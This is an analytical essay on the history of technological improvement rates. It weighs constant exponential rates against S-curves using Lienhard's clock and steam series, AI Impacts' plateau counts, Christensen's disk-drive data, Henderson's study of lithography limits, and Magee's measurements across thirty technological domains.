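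Watts dates the start of the changeover to 1807, when the North River Steamboat first ran successfully, and its end to 1907, when engine-powered tonnage in the United States first exceeded sailing tonnage. These dates track adoption, and a single disappointing schooner doesn't establish a trend. Showing that k fell for sailing ships would require something like the cost of moving a ton of cargo a mile in each decade, along with what shipbuilders spent on reducing that cost.

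Tyre cord, the fibre inside a tyre that carries the vehicle's weight, suits the theory better because its job stayed the same while the material changed. Manufacturers started with cotton and then moved to rayon, which Invention & Technology's *The Radial Revolution* describes as the typical material into the early 1960s. After that they increasingly used nylon and polyester. Foster gave each material its own S-curve of performance against research spending, with a new fibre overtaking the old one as the old one's curve flattened.

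However, the fibres differed in more than strength. Wilfong and Zimmerman (1973), both DuPont researchers, wrote in *Future organic tire fibers* that each fibre found its place through its "special attributes and overall performance". Nylon is stronger than rayon, but Time's *Industry Rescue for Rayon* reported that American carmakers all stayed with rayon because nylon tyres thumped after the car had been standing, and drivers thought something was wrong with the car. The nylon industry was trying to cure the thump. Research spending for that purpose adds nothing to the strength of the cord, so on a graph of strength against spending it would look like diminishing returns, even if it produced what buyers wanted.

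### Lienhard's thirty-year factors

The mechanical engineer John Lienhard made the boldest historical case for constant rates. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, assembled 14 histories, some from engineering texts, some from the *Guinness Book of World Records* and some from other researchers. He assumed that an inventor has about thirty productive years and asked by what factor, n, a technology improves in that time:

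Q/Q0 = n^((t − t0)/30)

This is the standard exponential in different units, with k = ln(n)/30. For the efficiency of steam plants, n is 2.5, so k is 3.1% a year and efficiency doubles every 23 years. For the accuracy of mechanical clocks, n is 1.96, so k is 2.2% a year and accuracy doubles every 31 years.

| Technology | Metric | Period | Improvement factor per 30 years, n | Improvement rate, k |
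|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.96 | 2.2% |
| Steam plants | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 2.1% |
| Drilled wells | Depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 3.1% |
| Refrigeration | Coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 10.2% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Height reached | 1926–1957 | 807 | 22.3% |

Lienhard concluded that each technology's rate, "once established, does not change", although technologies born later tend to have higher rates. He attributed the constant rate to engineers and their customers, who come to expect a certain percentage improvement from a device in a generation and neither demand nor absorb more. He offered no direct evidence about anyone's expectations, so the case rests on how straight the lines are.

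The clock series is the longest. Lienhard had to rely on historians' guesses for the error of medieval clocks, which range from 15 minutes to an hour a day. The series ends with a US Naval Observatory clock of 1904 that was off by 0.015 seconds a day. Because clocks improved at least 60,000-fold in between, the uncertainty about the starting point has little effect on k. It is about 2.1% if medieval clocks were off by 15 minutes a day and about 2.4% if they were off by an hour.

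That makes the five-century average fairly secure, but accuracy didn't rise steadily. In 1758 the best clock in Lienhard's data had an error of 0.102 seconds a day. Greenwich Observatory's clock of 1850 was less accurate, with an error of 0.149 seconds. By 1877 a clock at the Berlin Observatory had an error of only 0.025 seconds. Lienhard remarks that the 18th-century preoccupation with clockwork pushed accuracy above the trend line, and that later clocks fell back towards it. The record is thin, but someone looking at it in 1850 would have seen no improvement for nearly a century and could reasonably have concluded that mechanical clocks would not get any more accurate.

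The correlation between the clock data and the fitted line is 0.97, which is an R² of 0.94. The most stall-prone run in Basnet and Magee's simulation had an R² at least as high, so the close fit is not decisive.

### What happened to steam

Lienhard's steam series begins with Thomas Newcomen's engines, which converted about 0.6% of the heat in their coal into work. James Watt's best engine of 1784 converted 3.0%, and Ernst Alban's engine of 1843 converted 14.2%. After about 1850, efficiencies fell below the earlier trend. A plant of 1902 reached 26.8%, and a Parsons turbine of 1912 reached 24.8%.

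Alban's engine happens to fall exactly halfway between Watt's engine and the plant of 1902, which allows a simple comparison.

| Period | Efficiency at start and end | Improvement rate, k |
|---|---|---|
| 1784–1843 | 3.0% to 14.2% | 2.6% |
| 1843–1902 | 14.2% to 26.8% | 1.1% |

The rate fell by more than half. It had to fall eventually because efficiency cannot exceed 100%, and Lienhard's line, if extended, reaches that limit in 1911. On this metric, steam power is a good example for Foster. Lienhard handles the slowdown by ending the series, saying that steam power was "complete" by then because materials and the laws of thermodynamics limited it more than a lack of inventions did.

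The efficiency of steam power nearly doubled between 1843 and 1902, so it seems odd to call the technology complete. Lienhard thought that human ingenuity could never again improve its efficiency significantly, but other data show that the average efficiency of American plants still rose in several periods between 1920 and 1960. The average can rise because old plants close, so this doesn't prove that the best plants were getting much better. However, steam seems to have improved more slowly after 1850, and a rule that excludes those years removes the evidence that rates decline.

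### Coldness with and without a ceiling

Refrigeration also approached a physical limit, absolute zero, and yet Lienhard found no slowdown. He measured coldness by the inverse of the absolute temperature, subtracting its value at room temperature:

1/T − 1/298

where T is the lowest temperature reached, in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and 298 is a warm room. As T approaches zero, this number grows without limit. A person who simply counted degrees below room temperature would get a different answer from the same experiments.

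| Year | Lowest temperature (K) | Degrees below room temperature | Lienhard's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 233.2 | 65 | 0.0009 |
| 1877 | 82 | 216 | 0.009 |
| 1898 | 20.3 | 278 | 0.046 |
| 1908 | 4.2 | 294 | 0.23 |
| 1932 | 0.7 | 297 | 1.4 |

Measured in degrees, progress nearly stopped after 1898, and k fell from 7% a year in the first interval to 0.05% in the last. In Lienhard's metric, k was 13%, 8%, 16% and 8% over the four intervals, with no clear downward trend.

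Lienhard's metric has a good physical justification, because the minimum work needed to remove a joule of heat from something cold is proportional to it. That minimum is 2.6 joules at 82 K and about 70 joules at 4.2 K, so the last few degrees are much harder to reach than the first few. A physicist would probably prefer his metric, but refrigeration was already good enough for freezing meat by 1877.

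### Rules that keep the line straight

The rules that Lienhard lists at the start of the paper determine much of his result. He studies only improvement limited by human ingenuity, in a direction that engineers had a motive to pursue. He considers a technology complete if further inventions can't improve it indefinitely, and he excludes its later history. If a new development changes the character of a device, he treats it as a replacement for the old technology rather than an improvement to it.

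The completeness rule removes slowdowns near a ceiling, as it did with steam, but the replacement rule can remove accelerations. Lienhard ends his account of the mechanical clock in the 1920s, when electrical and atomic clocks brought what he calls enormous improvements in accuracy. He ends his account of refrigeration when physicists began cooling materials by demagnetising them, a method that reached a few thousandths of a kelvin by 1937. This raised his metric about 160-fold in five years, as much as the older methods had in roughly half a century.

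Requiring a motive for improvement makes it possible to discount a stall. The height balloonists reached rose from 84 feet to 9,000 feet within seven weeks in 1783, then increased little for well over a century, until fliers had breathing equipment. Lienhard attributes the gap to physical limits. He even cites ballooning as support for constant rates, on the grounds that growth resumed at its earlier pace.

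The result has some empirical content, because a technology that meets all his conditions could still have followed a curve, with k drifting down for decades before the technology was complete. The clock series in particular shows no such drift over five centuries. But unless someone applies the rules without looking at the data first, they make the claim that technologies improve at a constant rate harder to disprove, because they can be used to exclude the exceptions.

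Lienhard seems to have applied his rules for separating technologies unevenly. He counts an electrical part in a clock as a replacement, but his land transport series runs from steam cars to steam locomotives, then to an electric train, and finally to the racing cars of Malcolm Campbell and Craig Breedlove. Under the clock rule, those would be at least three technologies. The railway portion, taken separately, slows down. Trains went from 20 mph in 1808 to 57 mph in 1839, a k of 3.4%, and then to 131 mph in 1903, a k of 1.3%. Lienhard then drops trains because they could no longer keep up, and continues the series with racing cars. So the series behind his steady 2.1% for land transport combines several S-curves, or at least includes one.

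### Eleven series with plateaus

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology to help forecast AI, looked for the plateaus that Lienhard's lines pass over. His *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) divides eleven series into periods of progress and plateaus. It counts 23 periods of progress, which last 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which last 21 years on average.

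| Metric | Years of data | Plateaus: first year (length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Average fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30) |
| Average pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Average efficiency of steam plants | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Record altitude of a person | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Record land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
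| Record height of a structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Record temperature of a superconductor | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Record energy of a particle accelerator | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Record light intensity | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Record fibre-optic bandwidth times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Record span of a bridge | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

Going by these dates, progress resumed after 14 of the 18 plateaus, including 27-year plateaus in superconductors and land speed. The other four lasted until the end of the data or very nearly so, but three of those are in series that stop around 1970, so they may have ended later. Only the plateau in human altitude was still continuing when Heninger wrote.

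These are serious counterexamples to a simple S-curve, in which a technology that levels off stays level. They count equally against a constant k. Land speed appears in both Lienhard's and AI Impacts' collections, so the two can be compared directly. Lienhard has data points for 1935 and 1965 but none in between, so his line doesn't show most of a 24-year stall. The period after he published is stronger evidence. At a k of 2.1%, the record should have risen by about 75% in the 27 years from 1970, but AI Impacts counts all of that period as a plateau.

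Farm tractors raise a similar problem for Magee's side. Woo and Magee give tractor engines a k of 2.77% between 1920 and 1964, in work done per gallon of fuel, but in the series that AI Impacts uses, average fuel efficiency stopped improving in 1940. A single line fitted to the whole period would not show such a stop. If efficiency rose by 6.4% a year until 1940 and then stayed flat until 1964, the line would still have a slope of about 2.8%. This is only a possible explanation for the difference, because the two sources may have measured different tractors. Fitting the years before and after 1940 separately would be an easy way to check it.

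### Reading the plateau count

Multiplying out the averages gives about 460 years of improvement and 376 years on plateaus across the series. This count is too rough to show that a typical technology spends nearly half its life stalled.

Heninger identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis, so another reader might merge two periods or treat five flat years as noise. During the two accelerator "plateaus", progress slowed but did not stop. For structures, light and bridges, the count starts only where a trend becomes visible or the records look complete, which leaves out earlier decades that may have been flat.

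Eight of the eleven series consist of records, so they include only results that beat all earlier ones. A record series can't fall, and it stays flat when nobody tries to set a new record. For example, there were no new altitude records after 1970 because budgets didn't allow for sending people further from Earth than the Apollo missions had. An average for the tractors on farms in a given year lags behind the best new design because many of the tractors are old, and it can also change when farmers switch to a different size of tractor.

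AI Impacts suggests several causes for the plateaus. Some coincide with the Second World War, which moved research to other problems. Cheap fuel may have reduced the incentive to make tractors more efficient. Some designs may have reached their physical limits, or the best version of a basic layout, and regulation could have contributed. None of the series records how much effort went into improvement, so the dates alone can't show which of these causes were responsible. A plateau caused by war or cheap fuel would have nothing to do with the technology's age.

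### Where restarts come from

Robert Ayres, a physicist turned economist, thought that progress is uneven because technologies run into barriers and then break through them. He thought research is most productive just after a breakthrough, then becomes less so as inventors use up the opportunities it created, until they meet the next barrier. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, illustrates this with the marine clock. Scientists in the 17th century knew that navigators needed a clock that would keep time on a rolling ship. A spring-driven clock would work, but nobody could easily make good spring steel until Benjamin Huntsman developed his crucible process in the 1740s. John Harrison's prizewinning sea clock followed in 1759. In Lienhard's data it had an error of 0.143 seconds a day, close to that of the best clocks on land.

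On this view, more money for clockmakers in 1700 would have improved clocks little, because the advance they needed was in metallurgy. The Basnet–Magee model also has a domain draw on ideas from elsewhere, but here those ideas arrive much less evenly. Ayres argues that experts can usually foresee the opportunities, though not when they will arrive. However, his examples are all barriers that someone eventually overcame, so a forecaster can't use them to predict how long the next barrier will last or whether anyone will overcome it.

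In *Limit to improvement* (2009), Yu Sang Chang and Seung Jin Baek asked whether improvement meets a limit when one follows a whole function instead of a single device. They fitted several successive S-curves to historical data on energy, transport, and information and communication. They found that improvement had generally continued, mainly because new technologies kept taking over from mature ones. Many of the new technologies were already substantially better than the old ones at their first serious use, and then kept improving.

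If that is typical, part of the long-run improvement comes in jumps when one technology replaces another, and a smooth k for "transport" averages those jumps with the slower gains between them. Chang and Baek describe the improvement as being without limit, but a historical series can only show that people had not met a limit yet. Their categories are also about as broad as possible, which helps explain the continued improvement, since "transport" can pass from horses to trains to aircraft and "locomotives" can't.

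### How common slowdowns are

Two well-documented histories refute universal claims about improvement rates. Steam plants show that rates do not always hold steady, because k fell permanently as the technology neared a physical limit. Superconductors plateaued for decades and then improved again, so a plateau does not always mean that improvement has ended.

We can't infer from these histories how many technologies behave like steam and how many like superconductors, because nobody chose them at random. Foster wanted cases in which an established technology lost to a newcomer. Lienhard wanted technologies that people were eager to improve, and he left out the span of bridges and the height of buildings because he doubted that anyone pursued size for its own sake. AI Impacts found two of its longest plateaus, of 45 and 46 years, in those series. It took most of its series from its own earlier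 search for sudden jumps in performance, which are easiest to notice after a flat stretch.

Lienhard's 14 straight lines and Heninger's 18 plateaus don't really contradict each other, even though they studied some of the same technologies. To estimate how often improvement slows with age, a researcher would have to choose the technologies, their metrics and their boundaries before looking at the curves.

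## Disk drives, where parts levelled off and the whole did not

The business scholar Clayton Christensen avoided the problem of hand-picked examples by using records of every disk drive model introduced worldwide between 1970 and 1989. His two-part study, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), found that the industry as a whole improved at a steady rate, but the parts inside the drives followed S-curves.

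### A straight line for the industry

A disk drive stores data as magnetised spots on a spinning disk, and a head just above the surface writes and reads them. The usual performance metric is areal density, the number of bits per square inch of disk surface. Higher density fits more data on the same disk, so density largely determines a drive's capacity and its cost per bit.

In Christensen's data, density grew 34% a year (k = 0.29), or about 260-fold over 19 years. No S-curve is visible when density is plotted against time.

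Foster's curve has effort on its horizontal axis, so Christensen also plotted density against the industry's revenue, as a stand-in for engineering effort. He found increasing returns, whereas Foster's theory predicts diminishing returns for a maturing technology. But this evidence is weaker than it looks. When density grows 34% a year, the absolute gain also grows 34% a year, so the gain per dollar rises unless revenue grows even faster. In percentage terms, returns fell in any year when revenue rose, because the same 34% gain then cost more. Revenue is also a rough measure of effort, since firms can change the share they spend on engineering.

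Other records for the same years show slower growth. The Computer History Museum gives 50% a year up to 1971 and about 25% for the next 20 years. A chart of IBM's drives in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) also shows 25%. Growth of 25% a year for 19 years is a 69-fold improvement, far less than 260-fold. Christensen may have found faster growth because he included every manufacturer. If IBM's rivals started behind and caught up, the industry improved faster than its leader did.

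### Heads that reached their limits at different densities

The early drives used ferrite heads, small blocks of magnetic ceramic wound with wire. Manufacturers replaced these with thin-film heads, made by depositing and etching layers of metal, much as chips are made. Magneto-resistive heads, which came next, read data through changes in electrical resistance and can detect weaker magnetic fields. Christensen found that each type of head followed its own S-curve, so the industry's straight line of improvement was made up of successive S-curves.

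However, firms disagreed by nearly a factor of ten about the density at which a component had levelled off. At 34% a year, a tenfold difference is about eight years of progress.

This may be partly because a head's performance depends on the rest of the drive. Grochowski and Halem attribute the growth in density not only to new heads but also to better disk coatings, heads that fly closer to the surface and better signal processing. A head that had reached its limit in one company's drives could therefore still improve in another's.

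Rebecca Henderson (1994) reports in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* that Christensen also saw forecasts of maturity become self-fulfilling inside disk drive firms. If a company decides that ferrite heads have reached their limit, it moves its engineers to thin-film heads, and its ferrite heads stop improving. Abandoning a component early isn't necessarily a mistake, because the engineers may achieve more with its successor.

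Foster had argued that newcomers gain an advantage by moving to the next S-curve first. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers had this advantage in architecture (how the components fit together) but not in the components themselves. His history, *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), describes leading firms that aggressively developed new components for their main customers and ignored a series of emerging markets.

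Changes in architecture can alter the measured rate of improvement too. Grochowski and Halem show that the data stored per cubic inch of drive grew 25% a year with 14-inch and 10.8-inch disks, and about 100% a year once 3.5-inch drives took over. Faster growth in areal density accounts for some of that acceleration, but smaller drives also pack together better. A storage cabinet that held eight large drives could hold 256 small ones.

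### The receding limit of optical lithography

Henderson studied optical photolithography, which experts repeatedly expected to reach its limit. It prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Its main performance metric is the smallest feature it can print, which shrank from between 10 and 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in the late 1960s to well under one micron by 1994.

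Henderson collected costs and sales for every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The history looks like an S-curve, with rapid early progress and slower progress later, whether it is plotted against time or person-years of research. But nobody correctly predicted where progress would end.

Experts based their predictions on a sound formula from optics:

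smallest feature = c × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and c depends on the coating and the production process. In 1977 experts believed that c was about 1, that the numerical aperture could not exceed about 0.167, and that wavelengths much below 0.24 microns were impractical. These values put the limit at 1.44 microns. The table shows how the limit changes when each value is changed separately.

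| Assumptions | Wavelength (microns) | Numerical aperture | c | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Shortest practical wavelength | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lens | 0.240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better coating and process control | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

An aperture of 0.167 had seemed to be the limit because the dominant machines focused light with mirrors, which are difficult to adapt to larger apertures, and experts thought lens science was mature. A larger aperture also reduces the depth of focus, the vertical distance over which the image stays sharp. Chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature, which ruled out apertures above 0.17.

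Each of these constraints then loosened. Machines with glass lenses replaced those with mirrors, and Nikon and Canon entered the industry with much better lens designs. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the feature size, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better coatings and tighter control lowered c to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The optical formula was right, but experts had treated what lens makers and chip factories could do at the time as fixed.

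When Henderson wrote, experts had moved the predicted limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to stay at the leading edge for another three or four years. They were wrong again. *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (Hogan, 2002) reports that optical tools were by then routinely printing narrower lines. SemiWiki follows the technology down to the 14-nanometre chip generation, although such names no longer correspond to the width of any particular feature.

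The belief that optical lithography had little room left to improve led companies to invest in alternatives, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to the engineer Fabian Pease, the X-ray and electron-beam programmes produced imaginative machines but did not displace optical ones. The forecast was not self-fulfilling, because enough firms kept improving the lenses. A pessimistic firm can stall progress on its own component, but progress across the industry stalls only if nearly all firms give up.

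Henderson chose optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, so we can't conclude from this case that technologies usually exceed their predicted limits. The case does show that a correct physical law isn't enough to predict where a technology's limit lies.

### Disk density after 1989

Disk density began growing faster soon after Christensen's data end. Magneto-resistive heads arrived around 1991, and growth rose to 60% a year. A more sensitive version of the heads followed, and by 2003 density was doubling every year. Grochowski and Halem wrote that year that the limits people had predicted for magnetic recording had "all been proven wrong", but they expected growth to slow from 100% a year.

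Disk drive density grew 39% a year from 2003 to 2011, according to *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017), but only 8.5% a year from 2012 to 2025, according to *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026). Both teams work at IBM and use the densest product on the market each year.

| Period | Annual growth in areal density | Improvement rate, k | Years to double |
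|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 1971–1991 | 25% | 0.22 | 3.1 |
| 1991 to late 1990s | 60% | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| Late 1990s to about 2003 | 100% | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 2003–2011 | 39% | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 2012–2025 | 8.5% | 0.08 | 8.5 |

Estimates for the last period vary with the choice of years. *Current Data Storage Technologies* (US National Academies, 2024) gives 7.6% for 2009 to 2018, and David Rosenthal's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) gives about 11% since around 2010. Both are far below any earlier rate.

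Disk drives improved fastest in their fifth decade, so their rate of improvement, k, did not simply fall with age. In 1991, just before the technology's best decade, an observer could have looked back on 20 slow years and concluded that it was mature. The record doesn't support a constant rate either, because k fell by about three-quarters after 2011 and stayed low for 13 years.

A long-run average hides all of this. The first drive, in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch, and the densest product of 2025 stored about 2.1 trillion. Density therefore grew by an average of 35% a year over 69 years, almost exactly Christensen's figure.

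The same coincidence could make a poor forecast look good. The museum's figures imply a density of about 68 million bits per square inch in 1991. Extending that at 34% a year gives 24 billion for 2011, about 30 times below the real figure of 750 billion. By 2025 the same projection reaches 1.4 trillion, only a third below the real figure. The error shrank because actual growth had slowed to well under 34% a year.

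### Physics or shrinking budgets

The superparamagnetic effect is the main physical obstacle. A disk's coating consists of tiny magnetic grains, and if they are too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetism and erase the data. Engineers can use a coating that holds its magnetism more firmly, but it is harder for the head to write on. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, by Seagate's Jon Trantham (2026), describes a density of 3 trillion bits per square inch, at which each bit measures about 21 by 10 nanometres.

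Drive makers also cut development budgets and staff as the market for disks in personal computers shrank, according to TrendFocus, a market research firm. Fontana and colleagues report that density grew 39% in 2009, 20% in 2010, 18% in 2011 and not at all in 2012. They also report that industry revenue was steady at $33 billion to $34 billion from 2008 to 2011, peaked at $37.5 billion in 2012 and fell to $26.8 billion by 2016. Density growth slowed before revenue fell, which suggests that technical difficulty came first, though falling revenue may have prolonged the slowdown.

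Repeating Christensen's comparison with these later figures gives the opposite of his result. Density rose by 3.7 billion bits per square inch for each billion dollars of revenue between 2008 and 2011, and by 2.2 billion between 2011 and 2016. Returns diminished even when measured in absolute terms, which are more likely to show increasing returns.

The industry plans to get past this limit with heat-assisted magnetic recording, in which a laser briefly heats the spot that the head is writing. This allows writing on a coating that has smaller grains and holds its magnetization more firmly. Rosenthal notes that Seagate began shipping such drives in quantity in early 2025, 14 years after a laboratory demonstration. Bassani (2026) reports in *As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it* that large data-centre customers had approved drives with more than 4 terabytes per disk by March 2026. Trantham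 shows laboratory results of up to 7 terabytes per disk.

The new method could speed up improvement again, as happened in the 1990s, but the announced schedule implies slower growth than that. TechSpot reports that Seagate expects to send customers test drives with 5 terabytes per disk later in 2027. That would be a rise of 25% in a little under two years, or perhaps 14% a year.

Even that may be optimistic. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2025) compared the 15% growth in the industry's roadmap with the 8% it had achieved since 2012. eWeek reported an earlier forecast by the analysts IHS that density would reach 1,800 billion bits per square inch by 2016. It reached 1,100 billion that year and about 1,800 billion in 2024. Disk forecasters underestimated how long a limit would hold density back, unlike the lithography experts, who had expected a limit too soon.

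### Tape, flash and the choice of level

Magnetic tape is about as old as the disk drive and will eventually face the same superparamagnetic limit, but its density grew 19% a year between 2012 and 2025, more than twice as fast as that of disks. Age can't explain this difference. Tape's greater distance from the limit can explain it, since tape still stores only about a hundredth as much per square inch and its bits have plenty of room to shrink. However, tape engineers can also borrow techniques that disk makers have already developed, which makes progress easier.

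Flash memory, the storage in phones and laptops, holds data as electric charge in cells on a chip. The densest flash product overtook the densest disk in 2014. Flash density grew 31% a year from 2012 to 2025, reaching about 18,600 billion bits per square inch. If disks and flash count as a single technology, much of the slowdown disappears.

| Measure | Earlier annual growth | Annual growth, 2012–2025 |
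|---|---|---|
| Areal density of disks | 39% (2003–2011) | 8.5% |
| Areal density of disks or flash, whichever is higher | 39% (2003–2011) | 28% |
| Disk storage per dollar | about 43% (2000s) | 15% |

Under Magee's definition, disk drives and solid-state storage are separate domains. They serve the same function, but disk drives rely on magnetism and precise mechanics, while solid-state storage relies on semiconductors. Combining them is reasonable for someone who only cares about storing data in a small space, but the combined trend doesn't show whether disk drives slowed down.

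Areal density also includes the gains from stacking in flash but not in disks. Flash makers have kept density rising largely by stacking layers of cells within a chip. Disk makers stack platters, but a disk's areal density is measured on only one surface. Tom's Hardware reports that the capacity of the largest drives rose from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021, while areal density stayed near 1.1 trillion bits per square inch. Extra platters are part of the reason that growth in storage per dollar slowed less than growth in density. Disk makers can't keep adding them for long, because the space in a drive is limited.

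Christensen's result therefore depends on whether one measures a component, the disk industry or data storage as a whole. The heads he studied levelled off, but the disk industry did not do so until two decades later, and data storage as a whole kept improving quickly because some of it moved to chips. The right level to measure depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between ferrite and thin-film heads needs the curve for each component, while a phone maker needs the best density from any technology. The slowdown in disks does affect a library storing petabytes of records, because flash's density hardly matters to it as long as flash costs nearly five times as much per terabyte as disk.

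## Magee's measurements of thirty technological domains

The strongest evidence for constant improvement rates comes from measurements that Magee and his colleagues at MIT began publishing in 2006. They first studied categories even broader than data storage, measuring how well people could store, move or transform energy and information by any means. They later turned to narrower technological domains, and by 2020 they had released performance histories for 30 of them. A straight line fits each history at least tolerably on a logarithmic plot. But a line can fit well even when the rate is falling, and many of the histories end too early to include a late slowdown.

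### A century of energy and information

Heebyung Koh and Magee classified technologies by what they act on (matter, energy or information) and what they do to it (transform, transport, store, exchange or control). A battery stores energy, and a telephone cable transports information. Their 2006 paper covered the storage, transport and transformation of information. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) covered the same three operations for energy, mostly with records that begin in the 1880s and 1890s.

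For energy storage, their metrics were watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. They took the highest value in each period and fitted both a straight line and an exponential, and the exponential fitted better for all eight energy metrics. These are the rates per dollar:

| Function | Information: annual progress | Energy: annual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 26.2% (1920–2004) | 3.1% (1950–2005) |
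| Transport | 19.1% (1850–2004) | 4.3% (1889–2005) |
| Transformation | 30.9% (1890–2004) | 6.4% (1896–2002) |

Koh and Magee saw a clear sign of levelling off in only one of the two papers' 14 metrics, engine power per dollar. It improved very little over the last 60 years of the record, perhaps because engines also had to become quieter, cleaner and more economical. Yet the line fitted to this metric rises 6.4% a year, faster than their other two metrics for engines and motors, and has an R² of 0.74. A reader who saw only the growth rate and R² would think engines were still getting cheaper at a substantial rate.

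The leading design changed several times within some of these functions. Lithium batteries replaced lead-acid ones as the best store of energy per kilogram. In power lines, alternating current levelled off and high-voltage direct current continued the trend. Koh and Magee could not tell whether alternating current had reached a limit or engineers had moved to its successor. Either way, the succession of designs looks like a chain of S-curves.

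Some old designs kept improving, however. Lead-acid batteries date from 1859, and in 2005 they still stored more energy per dollar than any rival. The best energy storage per dollar rose about 3% a year from 1950, when the lead-acid design was 91 years old.

Koh and Magee also considered whether such trends are self-fulfilling. Lienhard had credited constant rates to people's expectations, and chip makers have long planned around Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Koh and Magee reply that nobody had noticed most of their trends, so nobody could have been trying to meet them. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, counted more than 40 long-term cases of exponential progress and said that only Moore's had been forecast. This is a good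 argument against the idea that published forecasts create the trends, but a weaker one against Lienhard's explanation, which requires only that engineers and customers are used to expecting a certain amount of progress.

### How the group builds a series

A technological domain is narrower than a function. Energy storage, for example, is a function that covers three domains, which are batteries, capacitors and flywheels. Domains are a harder test for the constant-rate view, because fewer new technologies can enter a domain and restart a stalled trend. A domain still contains many designs, though, and the battery domain includes both lead-acid and lithium batteries.

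The working paper *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) analysed 28 domains, for which Magee's group had collected more than 70 metrics. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) added permanent magnets and hybrid corn and published the data, just under 400 observations in total.

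The group looked for long, credible records in scientific articles, trade magazines and industry reports, and included as many technologies as it could find. This is reasonable, but the sample isn't random. People probably keep better records of technologies that are improving, and they may never have compiled a long record for a technology that stalled after ten years.

Only some of the chosen metrics follow Koh and Magee's practice of dividing an output by a constraint. The metric for optical telecommunications, for example, multiplies the data rate by distance and divides by cost. But the metric for aircraft is passenger-miles per hour, and the one for LEDs is lumens per lamp. A plane with twice as many seats therefore scores twice as high, even if it costs three times as much.

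A domain's measured improvement rate can depend heavily on the metric. Koh and Magee found that the power a transmission line carries, multiplied by distance, grew 13.2% a year, but only 4.3% a year when divided by construction cost. They considered their cost estimates unreliable, and the dataset uses the metric that grew faster. Singh and colleagues state that k is roughly the same for different metrics within a domain, which is hard to reconcile with the transmission line figures.

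Before estimating k by regression, the group discards every observation that does not beat all earlier ones, because a cheap laptop with a slow processor doesn't mean that computing has gotten worse. The remaining observations show the best that a domain could do at each date, which is what the theory is about.

Because the fit discards points that don't set a record, it can't show the final plateau that Foster predicts. If nobody beats a record for 15 years, the fitted series has no points in those years. If nobody ever beats it, the series ends at that record and the slope doesn't change.

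Where a series was long enough, the group also dropped all points before 1976, because it wanted to predict k from patents and its patent data start in that year. As a result, the k for electric motors may describe only the last 17 years of a record that runs from 1881 to 1993.

### The measured rates

The table lists 11 of the 30 domains. The number of points and the years shown are for the full published series, but some of the fits use fewer points and a shorter period.

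| Domain | Metric | k | R² | Points | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Data rate × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 0.93 | 13 | 1988–2002 |
| Industrial 3D printing | Speed and build volume against layer thickness, machine size and cost | 0.376 | 0.92 | 5 | 1991–2006 |
| Processors | Transistors per chip | 0.363 | 0.97 | 12 | 1972–2006 |
| Magnetic storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | 0.319 | 0.88 | 23 | 1970–2003 |
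| Passenger aircraft | Passenger-miles per hour | 0.122 | 0.98 | 12 | 1926–1975 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 0.94 | 35 | 1968–2009 |
| Superconductors | Critical temperature | 0.095 | 0.73 | 7 | 1970–1995 |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 0.070 | 0.95 | 13 | 1970–2004 |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 0.057 | 0.82 | 24 | 1896–2002 |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 0.031 | 0.84 | 11 | 1881–1993 |
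| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 0.012 | 0.80 | 20 | 1996–2015 |

Performance in optical telecommunications doubled every 13 months, while that of hybrid corn would take 58 years to double at its measured rate. This difference is the group's most secure finding because it is too large to be explained by any plausible error in the data.

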